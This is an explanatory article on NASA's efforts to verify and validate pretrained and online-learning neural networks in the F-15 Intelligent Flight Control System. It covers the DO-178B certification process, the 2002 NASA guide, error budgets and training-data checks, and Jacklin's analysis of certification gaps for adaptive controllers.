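# NASA Studies on Verifying and Validating Neural Networks in Flight-Critical Software

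## The F-15 research programme, the avionics software rules and two kinds of neural network

Verification means checking that software meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. For civil airborne software, developers do much of this work under DO-178B, a guidance document from 1992, or its 2011 successor, DO-178C. Both were designed for software that people write from requirements. A neural network instead gets its behaviour from an algorithm that adjusts a set of numbers until the network's outputs fit some data or reduce some error. From 1999 NASA flew such networks in the control system of a modified F-15 fighter, under its Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) programme. For about two decades, NASA centres and contractors studied what evidence could show that a network was safe in flight-critical software, whose failure could cause the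 loss of the aircraft.

### Why NASA wanted a network in the flight controls

A conventional flight control system turns the pilot's stick and pedal movements into movements of the control surfaces. Its control law uses gains, multipliers that set how strongly each surface responds, which engineers choose in advance from a model of the aircraft. Damage makes the model wrong. Some crews have landed badly damaged aircraft anyway, but in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues attribute most of those landings to very skilled and very lucky pilots. The project aimed to make survival depend less on skill and luck.

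The F-15's two stabilators, which are moving tail surfaces, supply most of its pitch and roll control. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, explains that if one stabilator freezes, a pitch command produces half the expected pitching moment and a good deal of unwanted roll. A control law designed for two working stabilators does not account for this. NASA hoped that a neural network could correct for the difference between the response the pilot commanded and the aircraft's actual response, without advance information about what had failed. NASA's public fact sheet *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002) also lists a secondary goal of developing ways to verify and validate neural networks for flight-critical use.

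### Pretrained and online-learning networks

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs $x_i$ by a number called a weight, $w_i$, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve $\varphi$, the activation function:

$$y = \varphi(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n)$$

In a feedforward network, the neurons are arranged in layers, and signals travel only forward, from the inputs through one or more hidden layers to the outputs. Because the activation function $\varphi$ is usually a nonlinear S-shaped curve, a modest number of neurons can reproduce fairly complicated relationships.

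Training sets a neural network's weights. In supervised learning, the most common form, an algorithm feeds the network examples with known answers, measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it, repeating the process many times. Engineers don't choose individual weights, and a single weight seldom means anything by itself. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study by NASA Langley and Honeywell for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the method's attraction as not needing a physical model of the process being learned. Its weakness is that the trained network bears little resemblance to that process, and the training data must contain all of the intended behaviour.

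A pretrained network's weights are fixed before take-off and do not change in flight. The F-15's pretrained network took in the Mach number, the angles at which the air met the aircraft and the positions of the control surfaces. It returned stability and control derivatives, which describe how strongly the aerodynamic forces and moments change with, for example, the angle of attack or the deflection of a stabilator. It served as a compact substitute for large tables of wind-tunnel data, and the same inputs gave the same outputs on every flight.

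An online-learning network changes its weights, or even its structure, during flight. IFCS used two designs. The first-generation design, the Dynamic Cell Structure (DCS), covers its input space with a graph of cells and adds cells as needed. One learning rule moves the cells, and another adjusts the strength of the links between them. IFCS used the DCS to store corrections to the derivatives and recall them when the aircraft returned to a similar flight condition.

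The second generation used a sigma-pi network, which computes a weighted sum of products of its inputs. In the simplified F-15 version, the network for the pitch axis had seven weights. Whenever the tracking error, the difference between the desired and actual response, exceeded a threshold, the software adjusted the matching weights. It repeated this calculation 80 times a second.

An online-learning network adjusts its settings in flight according to how the aircraft responds, so the same stick movement at the same speed and height can produce different commands on different days. Many other control laws also change their behaviour in flight, by looking up different gains for different airspeeds, but they do not learn, because engineers computed every entry in the table beforehand.

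### The flights, 1999 to 2009

The test aircraft, NASA tail number 837, was a preproduction two-seat F-15 with extra control surfaces (canards) ahead of the wing and a fully electronic control system with no mechanical backup. According to Bomben and colleagues, NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California was the responsible test organisation; NASA's Ames Research Center devised the neural network method; the Institute for Scientific Research in Fairmont, West Virginia, implemented the network within the control laws; and Boeing in St. Louis programmed the flight control computers and ran ground tests with the real hardware. Bosworth, the project's chief engineer, also lists West Virginia University, Georgia Tech and Texas A&M as academic partners in the slide set *F-15 IFCS*.

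The pretrained network flew first, on 15 flights in spring 1999, ending in April. According to Tech Briefs, it began in a passive mode, with its outputs going only to recording instruments. It then supplied derivatives to an experimental Boeing controller that was flying the aircraft, and the pilot could switch quickly back to the conventional mode.

The team had trained the network on aerodynamic data for square engine nozzles, but the aircraft had round ones. Engineers discovered the mistake only after the flights, when they traced the degraded pitch handling to the wrong derivatives (Williams-Hayes, 2004, *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*). Comparing the network with its training data would not have revealed the mistake, because the data described a different configuration. This was a validation error, and it would have been just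 as serious in an ordinary lookup table.

NASA reinstated the programme in 2001, and the team chose not to retrain the network. Instead, they used the nozzle error to test whether an online-learning system could find it and correct for it. The pretrained network flew again in 2002, and project flights resumed on 6 December, according to a NASA photo caption (NASA, 2002).

The first generation followed in summer 2003. An algorithm estimated the derivatives from the aircraft's motion, and the DCS network learned the differences between those estimates and the pretrained values. The flights were open-loop, so the system recorded the corrections and sent them to the control room but not to the aircraft's controller. A NASA release that SpaceNews carried presented the result as a step towards "learning, thinking" aircraft, which overstates what a passive test showed. The algorithm did detect the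 nozzle error, changing one pitch derivative by more than half. When Williams-Hayes put the corrections into a simulation, the predicted pitch handling improved from Level 2 to Level 1, the best band on the standard scale. This is evidence that the estimates were good, but not of how the aircraft would behave with the learning system in control.

That test did not take place until the second generation. The 2002 fact sheet gave early 2004 as the planned date, but aircraft 837 was still making structural flights in preparation in July 2005, according to NASA's *F-15B #837 Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS)* (2010). In 2006 pilots flew with an online-learning network that added its own commands to the controls, with and without simulated failures. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes a later set of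 revised networks, "Gen 2a". The aircraft made its last flight on 30 January 2009.

The original documents use the labels "direct" and "indirect" inconsistently. Bosworth calls the first generation indirect because it estimated the aircraft's properties and was meant to pass them to a controller, and the second direct because its network worked straight from the feedback error. The fact sheet labels the first generation "direct" and, in one place, the second "indirect". Bosworth's usage is standard in control engineering.

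### How DO-178B works

RTCA, a US standards body, developed DO-178B with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The FAA accepts DO-178B as a means of showing that airborne software meets the airworthiness regulations, but because it is guidance and not law, an applicant may in principle propose another means. This matters for neural networks because an applicant could offer substitute evidence where the usual kind cannot exist.

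The document mainly lists objectives, which are results the applicant must show, along with the activities that produce them and the records that prove them. The number of objectives that apply depends on the software level, which is set by the worst effect a fault could have. Level A covers software whose failure could prevent continued safe flight and landing, and Level E covers software whose failure has no effect on safety. AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?* gives fly-by-wire control as an example of Level A, so a civil counterpart of the F-15 system would have to meet every objective unless its designers could limit the network's influence.

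Level A is usually counted as having 66 objectives in DO-178B and 71 in DO-178C, but the longer list does not make the standard much harder. *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012) reports that the revision committee aimed to improve the text "without raising the bar", and Patmos' *DO-178B and DO-178C Differences* notes that one old objective became two. The supplements published with DO-178C were a more important change for learning systems. Those on formal methods (mathematical proof about software) and model-based development let an applicant replace some testing with analysis.

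Most of the objectives concern a chain of documents. As an invented example, suppose the system engineers decide that no command may load the airframe beyond a stated limit. The software team turns this into a high-level requirement that the software shall hold the commanded acceleration below a certain value. A low-level requirement then gives programmers details such as which variable to check, the number to compare it with, and what to output when the variable is too large. The source code implements the low-level requirement, and a compiler turns the code into the program that runs on the aircraft. Engineers must be able to trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code.

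Reviewers check each link against the one above it. At the higher levels, people other than the developers must do much of this checking. Testers then run requirements-based tests, each derived from a written requirement and given an expected result beforehand. In the example, a tester would enter a command just above the limit and check that the output equals the limit.

Structural coverage checks the requirements-based tests by measuring how much of the code they exercise. Level A software needs the strictest form, modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a branching decision can change the outcome on its own. Code that the tests do not reach points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

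Wilkinson and colleagues write that DO-178B and DO-178C define a way to verify that code meets its requirements, but take the requirements themselves as correct and complete. System and safety engineers are responsible for getting the requirements right, and they follow separate guidance. Software that faithfully reproduced the square-nozzle data could therefore pass every check against a requirement that specified those data.

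### What learning disturbs

Wilkinson and colleagues state that safety assurance assumes people can specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. A pretrained network makes specification harder because its weights come from training, so no low-level requirement explains why a given weight is 0.31 and not 0.29. But testers can examine the same network that will fly, and try it on as many inputs as their resources allow.

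With online learning, the code stays the same during flight, but the weights change, and they largely determine what the program does. Ground tests exercise the network at particular settings, while in flight it may reach others. Even seven weights confined to narrow ranges can take infinitely many combinations of values, and a tester would have to cover this learned state space. Testers also cannot say what output a test should produce without knowing what the network has learned up to that moment.

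The sigma-pi network's update rule is deterministic. Given the same flight twice, including the same sensor noise, it will produce the same weights, so the term "non-deterministic" in NASA's fact sheet misidentifies the difficulty with such software. Wilkinson and colleagues dropped the term partly for this reason, and asked instead how well engineers can understand and predict the effect of adaptation. An ordinary control law often depends on the past too, because it accumulates past error in an integrator. But its gains stay where the designers set them, and the usual stability calculations rely on that.

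### Research approval and civil certification

The IFCS flights neither needed nor produced a civil certificate. Dryden was responsible for flight, range and ground safety, and its own project staff formally verified and validated the later networks. Larson and colleagues describe a test plan built from mandatory "shall" statements, with scripted test procedures for each. A test conductor and a witness both recorded a pass or fail. This resembles requirements-based testing, but the project could set its own requirements and decide which failures to tolerate.

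The research programme could also restrict the flying until the remaining risk was acceptable. The 2006 flights stayed between 15,000 and 35,000 feet and below Mach 0.95, with two trained test pilots and a control room that cleared each switch selection before the crew made it. Limits on the network's commands and the ability to revert to the conventional control law protected against faulty network output. A civil type certificate, by contrast, has to cover every aircraft built to the design, with ordinary crews, in all the conditions for which the manufacturer seeks approval. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they knew of no adaptive controller of this type on any commercial aircraft.

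During Boeing's ground tests, pilots found several places where the cockpit interface did not match its design specification. The project accepted these discrepancies and kept its limited money for other things. That was sensible for a research aircraft monitored from a control room, but an applicant for a civil certificate would have had to account for each discrepancy to the certification authority.

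## NASA's 2002 process guide and the pretrained F-15 network

Three years after the pretrained network first flew, NASA's Dryden and Ames centres compiled a guide to checking networks of its kind, *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumann, 2002). The guide describes methods meant to support certification, with IFCS as the main example. It starts from IEEE/EIA 12207, a general standard for the software life cycle, and extends its checks on contracts, processes, requirements, design, code, integration and documentation with whatever a neural network seemed to need. The guide mentions DO-178B in a single paragraph, next to the NASA standards, and does not go through DO-178B's objectives.

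Most of the guide concerns the pretrained network. Mackall and colleagues think ordinary testing can work for this network if extra checks cover its training, because engineers can compute the expected outputs in advance.

In an earlier attempt sponsored by NASA, *Knowledge-Based Aircraft Automation*, Broderick (1997) went through NASA's software quality standard phase by phase and considered what would change for the F-15's neural controller. Dryden had already done something similar for knowledge-based systems, which reason from stored facts and rules, as Duke described. Broderick kept the reviews and the acceptance tests. He replaced unit testing of the network with an evaluation of its training, held back a fifth of the data for testing, and judged the results statistically. One of his test criteria was that the output could not harm the pilot or the aircraft under any circumstances,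 a reasonable requirement that no finite set of tests can show a system meets.

### What the specification required

An appendix to the 2002 guide contains a sample specification for the pretrained network. The project had flown the network as Class B software, the category for experimental vehicles. Mackall and colleagues note that the specification provides only some of the information that Class A, the category for manned flight vehicles, would need.

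The pretrained network is a collection of small networks, each with one or two hidden layers. Together they use eight inputs: Mach number, altitude, angle of attack, sideslip (the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from the side) and the positions of the stabilators, canards, rudders and ailerons. Each small network takes only three to five of these, which makes testing much easier. Testing ten values of each input requires 1,000 combinations for three inputs and 100,000 for five, but 100 million for all eight. The collection had to fit in 512 KB of permanent memory and 256 KB of working memory, and run about 40 times a second on the aircraft's Motorola 88000 processor.

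The training data covered altitudes from 5,000 to 50,000 feet and speeds from Mach 0.2 to 1.6, but did not include the landing configuration or the effects of vectored thrust. The software clamps each input to the trained range before it reaches the network, so the network never extrapolates. But the output does not show when the aircraft has left that range. At 2,000 feet, for example, the network returns the derivatives for 5,000 feet. This mattered little for a research aircraft that used the network only at altitude, but it would matter for a civil aircraft during landing.

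One of the clamps also creates a jump in the network's input. It limits the angle of attack to 20 degrees if the aircraft is at or below Mach 0.85 or at or above 25,000 feet, and to 14 degrees otherwise. If an aircraft at 20,000 feet with an angle of attack of 18 degrees accelerates through Mach 0.85, the angle that the network receives drops at once from 18 to 14 degrees. Checking the smoothness of the network would not reveal this, because the jump happens before the input reaches the network.

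The specification has gaps that would make testing harder. Some of the small networks had large errors in parts of the flight envelope (the range of speeds and altitudes), so the developers restricted them to a smaller range. According to a note, no data exist on which networks these were. The guide's main text gives the number of coefficients as 26, while the specification has 34 training sets and 44 outputs. These counts may describe different things, but the guide does not reconcile them, and a tester needs to know how many outputs to check.

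### The error budget

For each derivative, let $y$ be the value in the aerodynamic database, $\hat{y}$ the network's output and $R$ the range of values that the derivative takes. The specification asks for approximately

$$\max|\hat{y}-y| < 0.15R \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{\text{mean}\,(\hat{y}-y)^2} < 0.05R$$

The second quantity is the root-mean-square (rms) error, which gives large errors extra weight. The same specification later requires an "average" error below 5%, which is a looser requirement because an average error is never larger than the rms error.

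An error limit based on the range can be large relative to small values. The guide prints sample training data for one coefficient, labeled CZ2, with values from about −0.0071 to 0.0073. Fifteen percent of that range is about 0.0022, so for a sample value of 0.00093, the network could return −0.0012 and still pass. A wrong sign is serious for some derivatives. For example, the sign of the pitching-moment derivative with respect to angle of attack shows whether the aircraft tends to resist a disturbance or amplify it.

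The specification also applies the same 15% limit to every derivative, although earlier work on this database had suggested that the limit should vary. *An Examination of Aircraft Aerodynamic Estimation Using Neural Networks* (Totah, 1995) found that a network had to be within 3.77%, 15% or 50%, depending on the derivative's sensitivity and importance. If Totah measured error in the same way as the specification, the 15% limit allows about four times the acceptable error in the most critical derivatives and is stricter than necessary for the least critical.

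The specification partly makes up for this by requiring tests of the whole control system. Engineers had to raise three primary derivatives by 100% and lower them by 50%, and show that the flying qualities stayed acceptable. In 1999 the aircraft flew with an error of roughly this size in one pitch derivative because of the nozzle mismatch. FlightGlobal reported that NASA found the system "operated extremely well" but overshot a little in pitch, and that some pilots found it "a bit sloppy". The controller could apparently tolerate a large error, though the aircraft handled somewhat worse.

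Engineers also had to add errors to all eight inputs, for example up to 2 degrees in angle of attack and 0.04 in Mach number. They did this at only two flight conditions, Mach 0.64 at 16,000 feet and Mach 1.35 at 34,000 feet. Neither is near the speed of sound, where Mackall and colleagues warn that control gains can change rapidly and the network has to be more accurate. The 1999 flights went from Mach 0.6 to 1.2, passing through the region that the two test points missed.

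### Checks on the training

At the requirements stage, reviewers confirm that the specification names the learning algorithm, the rule for stopping it, the network's topology (the number and arrangement of its neurons) and the contents of the training set. For the F-15 the algorithm was Levenberg–Marquardt, which improves the weights $w$ in repeated steps:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - (H + \lambda I)^{-1}g$$

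Here $g$ is the gradient, which gives the change in error for a small change in each weight. $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes with the weights, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When the number $\lambda$ is large, the algorithm takes short steps directly downhill, which is slow but reliable. When $\lambda$ is small, it uses $H$ to jump towards the minimum, which is fast near the minimum but can go badly wrong elsewhere. The algorithm starts with a large $\lambda$ and adjusts it so that every step reduces the error.

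This does not guarantee the smallest possible error, because the search can settle in a local minimum, a point lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall. An appendix by Schumann illustrates the problem by applying three search algorithms to the same function of two variables. One found the minimum, one slowed to a halt far from it, and one diverged.

Stopping rules need their own check. Training may stop when the error falls below a chosen value, after a fixed number of steps, or when progress stalls, but none of these proves that the network has learned what it should. In an example from IFCS, Schumann trained a network with the software's default settings, which ended training once the sum of the squared errors fell below 0.001. Training ended with "success" after only 100 steps because the outputs were so small that even a poor network had a small error.

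For the printed sample of training data, a network that returned zero for all 15 rows would have a sum of squared errors of about 0.0002, well under the threshold. But its worst error would be about half of the sample's range, so it would fail the 15% limit. Scaling the data to a common size before training avoids this problem and also helps with inputs such as altitude and Mach number, whose values differ by a factor of tens of thousands.

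No formula gives the right topology, so designers either enlarge a small network or shrink a large one. A network with too few weights cannot represent the function, while one with too many can fit the training points and behave badly between them. Reviewers therefore compare errors on training data with errors on separate test data, and use sensitivity analysis to look for unexpected jumps between points. They also check that each output stays within its permitted range. The software can clip an out-of-range output to the nearest limit, but clipping does not correct wrong values within the range.

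Not everyone agreed that the training needed checking. According to a US patent, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, training can be unpredictable, but the finished network always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can verify it completely without considering how it got its weights. That is right if they can bound the network's error for every possible input. *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications* (2002) describes a technique that does this for one type of network. The process in the 2002 guide relies on test points instead, so it cannot guarantee how the network behaves on the inputs in between. Good training practice then makes a hidden fault less likely, but it is weaker evidence than a bound.

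### How much training data is enough

Mackall and colleagues relate the number of training patterns, $N$, to the number of weights, $W$, and the allowed error, $e$. They give the relation as an inequality, but their worked example makes the intended use clear:

$$N \approx \frac{W}{e}$$

For an error of 1%, the training set should have 100 patterns for each weight. For 5% it needs 20.

The F-15 training sets had between about 500 and 100,000 records, so the rule constrains the design at least for the smaller sets. With 500 records, a limit of 5% allows 25 weights. A network with three inputs and one hidden layer uses five weights for each hidden neuron, plus one constant at the output, so it could have four hidden neurons. A limit of 1% allows only five weights, too few for even one hidden neuron. For the largest set, the 1% limit allows 1,000 weights.

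The rule is much less useful as evidence of safety. The guide does not define $e$ as a maximum, average or rms error, and the difference matters when the specification sets separate limits for the worst case and the typical case. Rules of this form come from the theory of networks that classify inputs, where $e$ is the fraction of new cases that the network gets wrong. They assume that the new cases resemble the training cases. A network could meet such a rule and still have one large error at an unusual combination of speed and angle. The rule also counts patterns whether or not each one adds information, which is a problem in the guide's own sample.

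### What the sample tables test

The guide asks for test data that are independent of the training data. It prints excerpts from a training set and a test set for the CZ2 coefficient, both at Mach 0.2. The training rows are at angles of attack of −4 and −2 degrees, and the test rows are at −4 and −3 degrees, mostly at sideslip angles that the training set does not contain.

At −4 degrees, the training value is 0.000371 at 2 degrees of sideslip and 0.00093 at 5 degrees. Their midpoint rounds to 0.00065, the printed test value at 3.5 degrees. The other rows follow the same pattern. In the table below, the "straight line" columns give linear interpolations between the nearest printed training rows, in millionths.

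| Sideslip (degrees) | Test value at −4° | Straight line at −4° | Test value at −3° | Straight line at −3° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 | 185.5 | 287 | 288.3 |
| 3.5 | 650 | 650.5 | 1,006 | 1,009.8 |
| 6.25 | −415 | −414.0 | 812 | 819.3 |
| 8.75 | −3,103 | −3,101.5 | −440 | −427.8 |
| 11.25 | −5,108 | −5,105.5 | −775 | −757.5 |
| 13.75 | −6,430 | −6,426.5 | −193 | −170.0 |
| 17.5 | −6,080 | −6,074.5 | 3,245 | no training row |

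The differences grow with sideslip, so rounding does not explain all of them, but the largest is 23 millionths, less than 0.2% of the sample's range. For practical purposes, the test values lie on straight lines between training values.

Some of the training rows are interpolated too. At both −4 and −2 degrees, the value at 7.5 degrees of sideslip is the midpoint of the values at 5 and 10, the value at 12.5 is the midpoint of those at 10 and 15, and the value at 2 lies on the line between those at 0 and 5. The database probably had entries only every 5 degrees of sideslip, in which case 6 of the 15 training rows add nothing to the other 9. They still count as patterns in the rule for the size of the training set, so a developer could satisfy the rule just by interpolating more rows.

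The test has some value because a network with too many weights can match every training point but swing wildly between them, and test points in the gaps would catch this. A network that passes is a good copy of the table, including the assumption that the coefficient changes linearly between entries. The tables cannot show whether the real aircraft behaves that way, just as they could not have revealed the nozzle mismatch.

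Mackall and colleagues come close to this point when they write that training data must represent the conditions of use and account for the aircraft's configuration, such as the position of the flaps and landing gear. A reviewer who applied that advice to the nozzles would have found the error. But the guide has no step that compares the training data with measurements from the aircraft that will fly.

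NASA could have made at least part of such a comparison. *Real-Time Stability and Control Derivative Extraction From F-15 Flight Data* (Smith, Moes and Morelli, 2003) describes work on estimating the derivatives from the aircraft's motion. Moes, Smith and Morelli report that the pitch estimates were usually accurate enough and settled after about five seconds of control inputs. Some of the roll and yaw estimates were less accurate because the signals were weak compared with the noise. Flight data could therefore have provided a useful check on the pitch derivatives, and a rougher check on some of the others, before anyone relied on the network.

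### Code and integration

Broderick had ruled out white-box testing, which examines the code's internal workings, because a network cannot be tested until it has been trained. Mackall and colleagues disagreed, because NASA researchers had divided the network code into modules that testers could check separately. The two positions are compatible. White-box tests can show that the program multiplies, adds and applies the activation function correctly, but they cannot show whether the weights are good, because the operations are the same either way.

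The code still deserves careful testing. The F-15 network used a digital approximation of its activation function, the hyperbolic tangent, and Schumann warns that library functions can be inaccurate for some inputs. He also found that a standard sine function took much longer for some inputs than for others, which could matter for software that has to finish its calculation 40 times a second.

When engineers move a pretrained network to a new system, they must check that loading has not altered the weights and that the new version matches the old one. The F-15 project needed this check because it reused its 1999 network. Unlike most checks on training, this one can be nearly conclusive because the correct weights are already known. However, a faithful copy keeps any mistakes in the original, including the nozzle error.

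Integration checks covered the connections between the pretrained network, the algorithm that estimated derivatives in flight and the DCS. If the estimates arrived in a different form from the network's outputs, the system would compare the aircraft with the wrong model and could produce false corrections. The complete system then went through increasingly realistic simulators before flight.

### The part on online learning

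Mackall and colleagues say they do not cover online learning fully because NASA was still researching it. For the DCS, they suggest comparing different versions of the software, inspecting graphs of the output, testing each module's code, and examining the whole boundary between neighbouring regions instead of just its corners and midpoints. They also suggest measuring how long the network takes to adapt, and they list the properties a Lyapunov function must have to prove that the learning is stable.

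Two versions of the DCS can agree and both be wrong, and a graph helps only someone who knows the right answer. The aerodynamic database provided the right answers for the pretrained network, but no comparable data existed for the unforeseen damage that the DCS was meant to handle.

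## NASA Ames compares DO-178B with controllers that learn in flight

The 2002 guide left most questions about online learning to later research and did not go through DO-178B. Researchers at Ames and Dryden took up both tasks from about 2004. The main text is *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (2008), by Stephen Jacklin of Ames. It covers controllers that adjust themselves or estimate the aircraft's properties in flight, which includes the methods of both IFCS generations but not ordinary controllers that look up stored gains. Jacklin barely discusses pretrained networks.

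Jacklin reports that the FAA had not certified any adaptive controller of this kind for civil airspace. Applicants could propose another means of compliance, but nobody had defined one, so developers generally treated DO-178B as a list of requirements.

### Which parts of DO-178B learning makes harder

Jacklin reduced DO-178B to 25 items, most of them documents that the applicant has to produce, and marked six as harder for adaptive software. These were the performance requirements, the software requirements, the verification plan, the test cases and procedures, the life-cycle data (the records of development) and the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, in which the applicant tells the authority early on how it intends to show compliance. Jacklin thought the first four were the main problems, and that the other two were hard partly because of them.

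He did not mark any item as impossible. His list cannot show how many of the 66 Level A objectives a learning controller would meet, because it groups related topics and has no row for structural coverage or independent checking. Wilkinson and colleagues later made a more detailed comparison with DO-178C.

The table below groups Jacklin's judgments by development stage. It also draws on a 2005 paper by Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, and on Jacklin's 2006 slides, *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*. "As written" means no harder than for conventional software.

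| Stage | Online-learning network | Reason given | Pretrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Development, configuration and quality plans: as written. Verification and certification plans: only with added evidence | No approved example shows what is adequate | Silent |
| Requirements | Only with added evidence | The usual measures assume that gains stay fixed | Silent |
| Design | Design standards and traceability: as written. Two dissimilar versions as a safeguard: no method yet | Two learning controllers can reach the same result by different paths | Silent |
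| Coding | As written | Equally difficult for conventional software | Silent |
| Testing | Only with added evidence | Nobody knows the correct weights in advance, and several sets may be correct | Rules extracted from the network might show whether training found the best solution |
| Structural coverage | Existing analysis usable, at least in part | Hard to complete for any very large program | Silent |
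| Configuration control | As written | Equally difficult for conventional software | Silent |

The last column is nearly empty because these papers are about learning after deployment. The gaps don't mean that pretrained networks would pass.

Jacklin's slides overstate DO-178B's structural coverage requirement. They describe its strictest form as evaluating every possible outcome for every possible input. Nelson (2003), in *Certification Processes for Safety-Critical and Mission-Critical Aerospace Software*, gives the example of a decision that depends on "A and (B or C)". The three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests can show that each condition can change the outcome on its own.

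Coverage is easier to achieve for a learning controller, but less informative. The F-15's sigma-pi network changed its weights only when the tracking error exceeded a threshold. If the code makes that comparison in a single decision, one test above the threshold and one below it would fully cover the decision, whatever weights the network held.

### Could a learning controller reach Level A?

V. Santhanam, a Boeing engineer, asked this question in the title of a talk at a NASA and FAA software conference in Norfolk, Virginia, in July 2005. The DO-178B process relies on software behaving in service as it did in testing, and many people thought that learning software could not do this. According to Jacklin and colleagues, Santhanam pointed out that adaptive software is deterministic, producing the same outputs from the same starting conditions and inputs. Jacklin also cites the talk for the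 broader claim that developers could satisfy every DO-178B guideline with the methods they already used.

Jacklin and colleagues accepted the point about determinism but thought it did not resolve the main difficulty. A learning controller may have to restart in flight, either because its computer reboots or because the pilot switches adaptation on, and nobody can guarantee the same starting conditions each time. The paper gives the example of a search that settles in a local minimum from one starting point and finds the global minimum from another. The same software, working as designed, could therefore learn different things after two restarts. A designer could make it load the same weights each time, but the aircraft's speed, altitude and damage would still differ.

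Jacklin agreed that a developer could write all the documents DO-178B requires, but the standard has no measure of whether a test plan for a learning controller is good enough. The FAA makes that judgment with its designated engineering representatives, whom it authorises to approve much of the evidence on its behalf. Without an earlier approved system, they would have little to compare a new plan with.

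DO-178B's alternative methods don't easily get around this. Nelson lists formal methods, exhaustive input testing, product service history and software reliability models, although DO-178B did not consider reliability models mature enough for safety-critical use. An applicant must explain the chosen method in the certification plan and show that it satisfies the objectives. A new type of controller has no service history, and exhaustive testing would have to cover the learned weights as well as the inputs.

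Santhanam's argument seems right about the code, but correct code does not settle whether the learned weights keep the aircraft controllable.

### Requirements for damage nobody has described

Engineers specify an ordinary controller with well-known measures such as gain margin, which is how much the gain can increase before the control loop becomes unstable. Jacklin argues that such measures lose their meaning when the controller keeps changing its gains. He also notes that describing every possible upset, degree of control-surface failure and extent of damage in advance would take an infinite set of conditions. A requirement such as "the aircraft shall remain controllable after damage" expresses the purpose, but a tester can't derive a pass/fail criterion from it.

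A requirement would also have to specify when the controller is active. Jacklin suggests that if the pilot has to switch it on, the FAA might treat it as a pilot aid and certify it at a lower safety category. His example is the wings-level button on a Cirrus autopilot, which can recover the aircraft from 75 degrees of roll and 50 degrees of pitch. The FAA certified the button as part of the autopilot. Jacklin also worries that a malfunctioning adaptive controller could make a healthy aircraft unflyable. A switch would reduce that risk, but it would help much less once the aircraft is damaged and the pilot depends on the controller.

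Gupta, Guenther and colleagues from Ames and Dryden looked for usable criteria for the second-generation IFCS controller. They explained that general numerical criteria are hard to set for piloted aircraft because the pilot makes the final judgment, which depends on the type of aircraft and the phase of flight. They therefore proposed separate criteria for two periods. While the network is adapting, the criteria limit how far the aircraft swings after a failure. Once the network has adapted, they cover how well the aircraft follows the pilot's commands and how much it moves in directions the pilot did not command.

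The team fitted a simple model to the aircraft's pitch response in simulation. A US military standard gives acceptable ranges for some of the model's parameters. For the undamaged aircraft, the fit gave a damping of 1.1, a natural frequency of 2.9 radians per second and a delay of 0.005 seconds. For the damaged aircraft with a fully trained network, the values were 0.63, 2.02 and 0.026. A requirement could include limits on such parameters. But the model fitted the damaged aircraft less well, so the values are less reliable in that case, which is the one NASA built the network for.

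The team also simulated faults in the canards by changing how strongly they responded to commands. The network noticeably reduced the pitch overshoot when the canards moved the wrong way. The overshoot was smaller when they moved the right way but too far, and the network made essentially no difference to it. The network would therefore have met a requirement to reduce the overshoot at one end of the tested range and failed it at the other.

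### Tests without a known answer

Testing a learned result is easiest when there is only one correct set of weights. Jacklin explains why there often isn't. Suppose that two accelerometers on a wing both measure the same acceleration $a$, and that a network multiplies their readings by the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. The output is

$$w_1a + w_2a = (w_1+w_2)\,a$$

Weights of 1 and 2 give the same output as weights of 0 and 3, so no amount of flight data can show which pair is "correct".

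He also counts inputs as dependent if one is the square of another, as can happen in networks that multiply inputs together. This is too broad, because data from a few different speeds are enough to separate the effect of speed from that of its square. In steady flight, though, the two are nearly dependent. Between Mach 0.75 and 0.76, the square of the Mach number $M$ stays within 0.000025 of the straight line $1.51M - 0.57$. Sensor noise could easily hide such a small difference.

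Good control can stop a controller from learning. Once the error is small, the corrections to the weights are small too, and the algorithm may start fitting sensor noise. Engineers can add a small extra signal to the controls to keep the data informative, though this makes control somewhat worse. They can also turn off learning when the error is low, as the F-15's threshold did. Jacklin considers such fixes hard to verify by analysis but fairly easy to evaluate in simulation.

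The usual response is to test the learning algorithm and the controller together and judge how the aircraft behaves, not whether the weights are correct. Jacklin objects that this gives up the chance to show that the learning itself works. He suggests also running the algorithm on artificial aircraft models with a single known solution. Testers would then have the expected result that requirements-based testing needs, but only for the algorithm under ideal conditions. A network with more weights than the data can determine would remain unverified.

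The number of parameter combinations to test is another obstacle. Jacklin describes simulations that try every combination of chosen values. Three parameters with five values each require $5^3 = 125$ runs (his paper prints 243, which is $3^5$). Adding the seven weights of the F-15's pitch network, also with five values each, would raise the total to $5^{10}$, or nearly 10 million.

### An approved configuration that changes in flight

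DO-178B requires a configuration index, which records the software the authority is approving. Nelson lists its contents, including the source code, the executable program, the build instructions and any checks that the data are intact. Jacklin marks configuration control as no harder for adaptive software, which is reasonable for the program files because they do not change in flight.

This argument is less convincing for the weights. A developer can list a pretrained network's weights in the index, but an online-learning network's weights change in working memory, so the index can record only their starting values. If the software kept the changed weights after landing, two aircraft with identical paperwork could soon behave differently.

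Jacklin treats the problem as a difference between the behaviour that engineers tested and the behaviour in service. He suggests narrowing this difference with runtime monitors, such as the project's confidence tool, which estimated how uncertain the network's output was. Such a monitor could warn of trouble in flight, but the authority would still not know beforehand which weights it was approving.

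### The research Jacklin asked for

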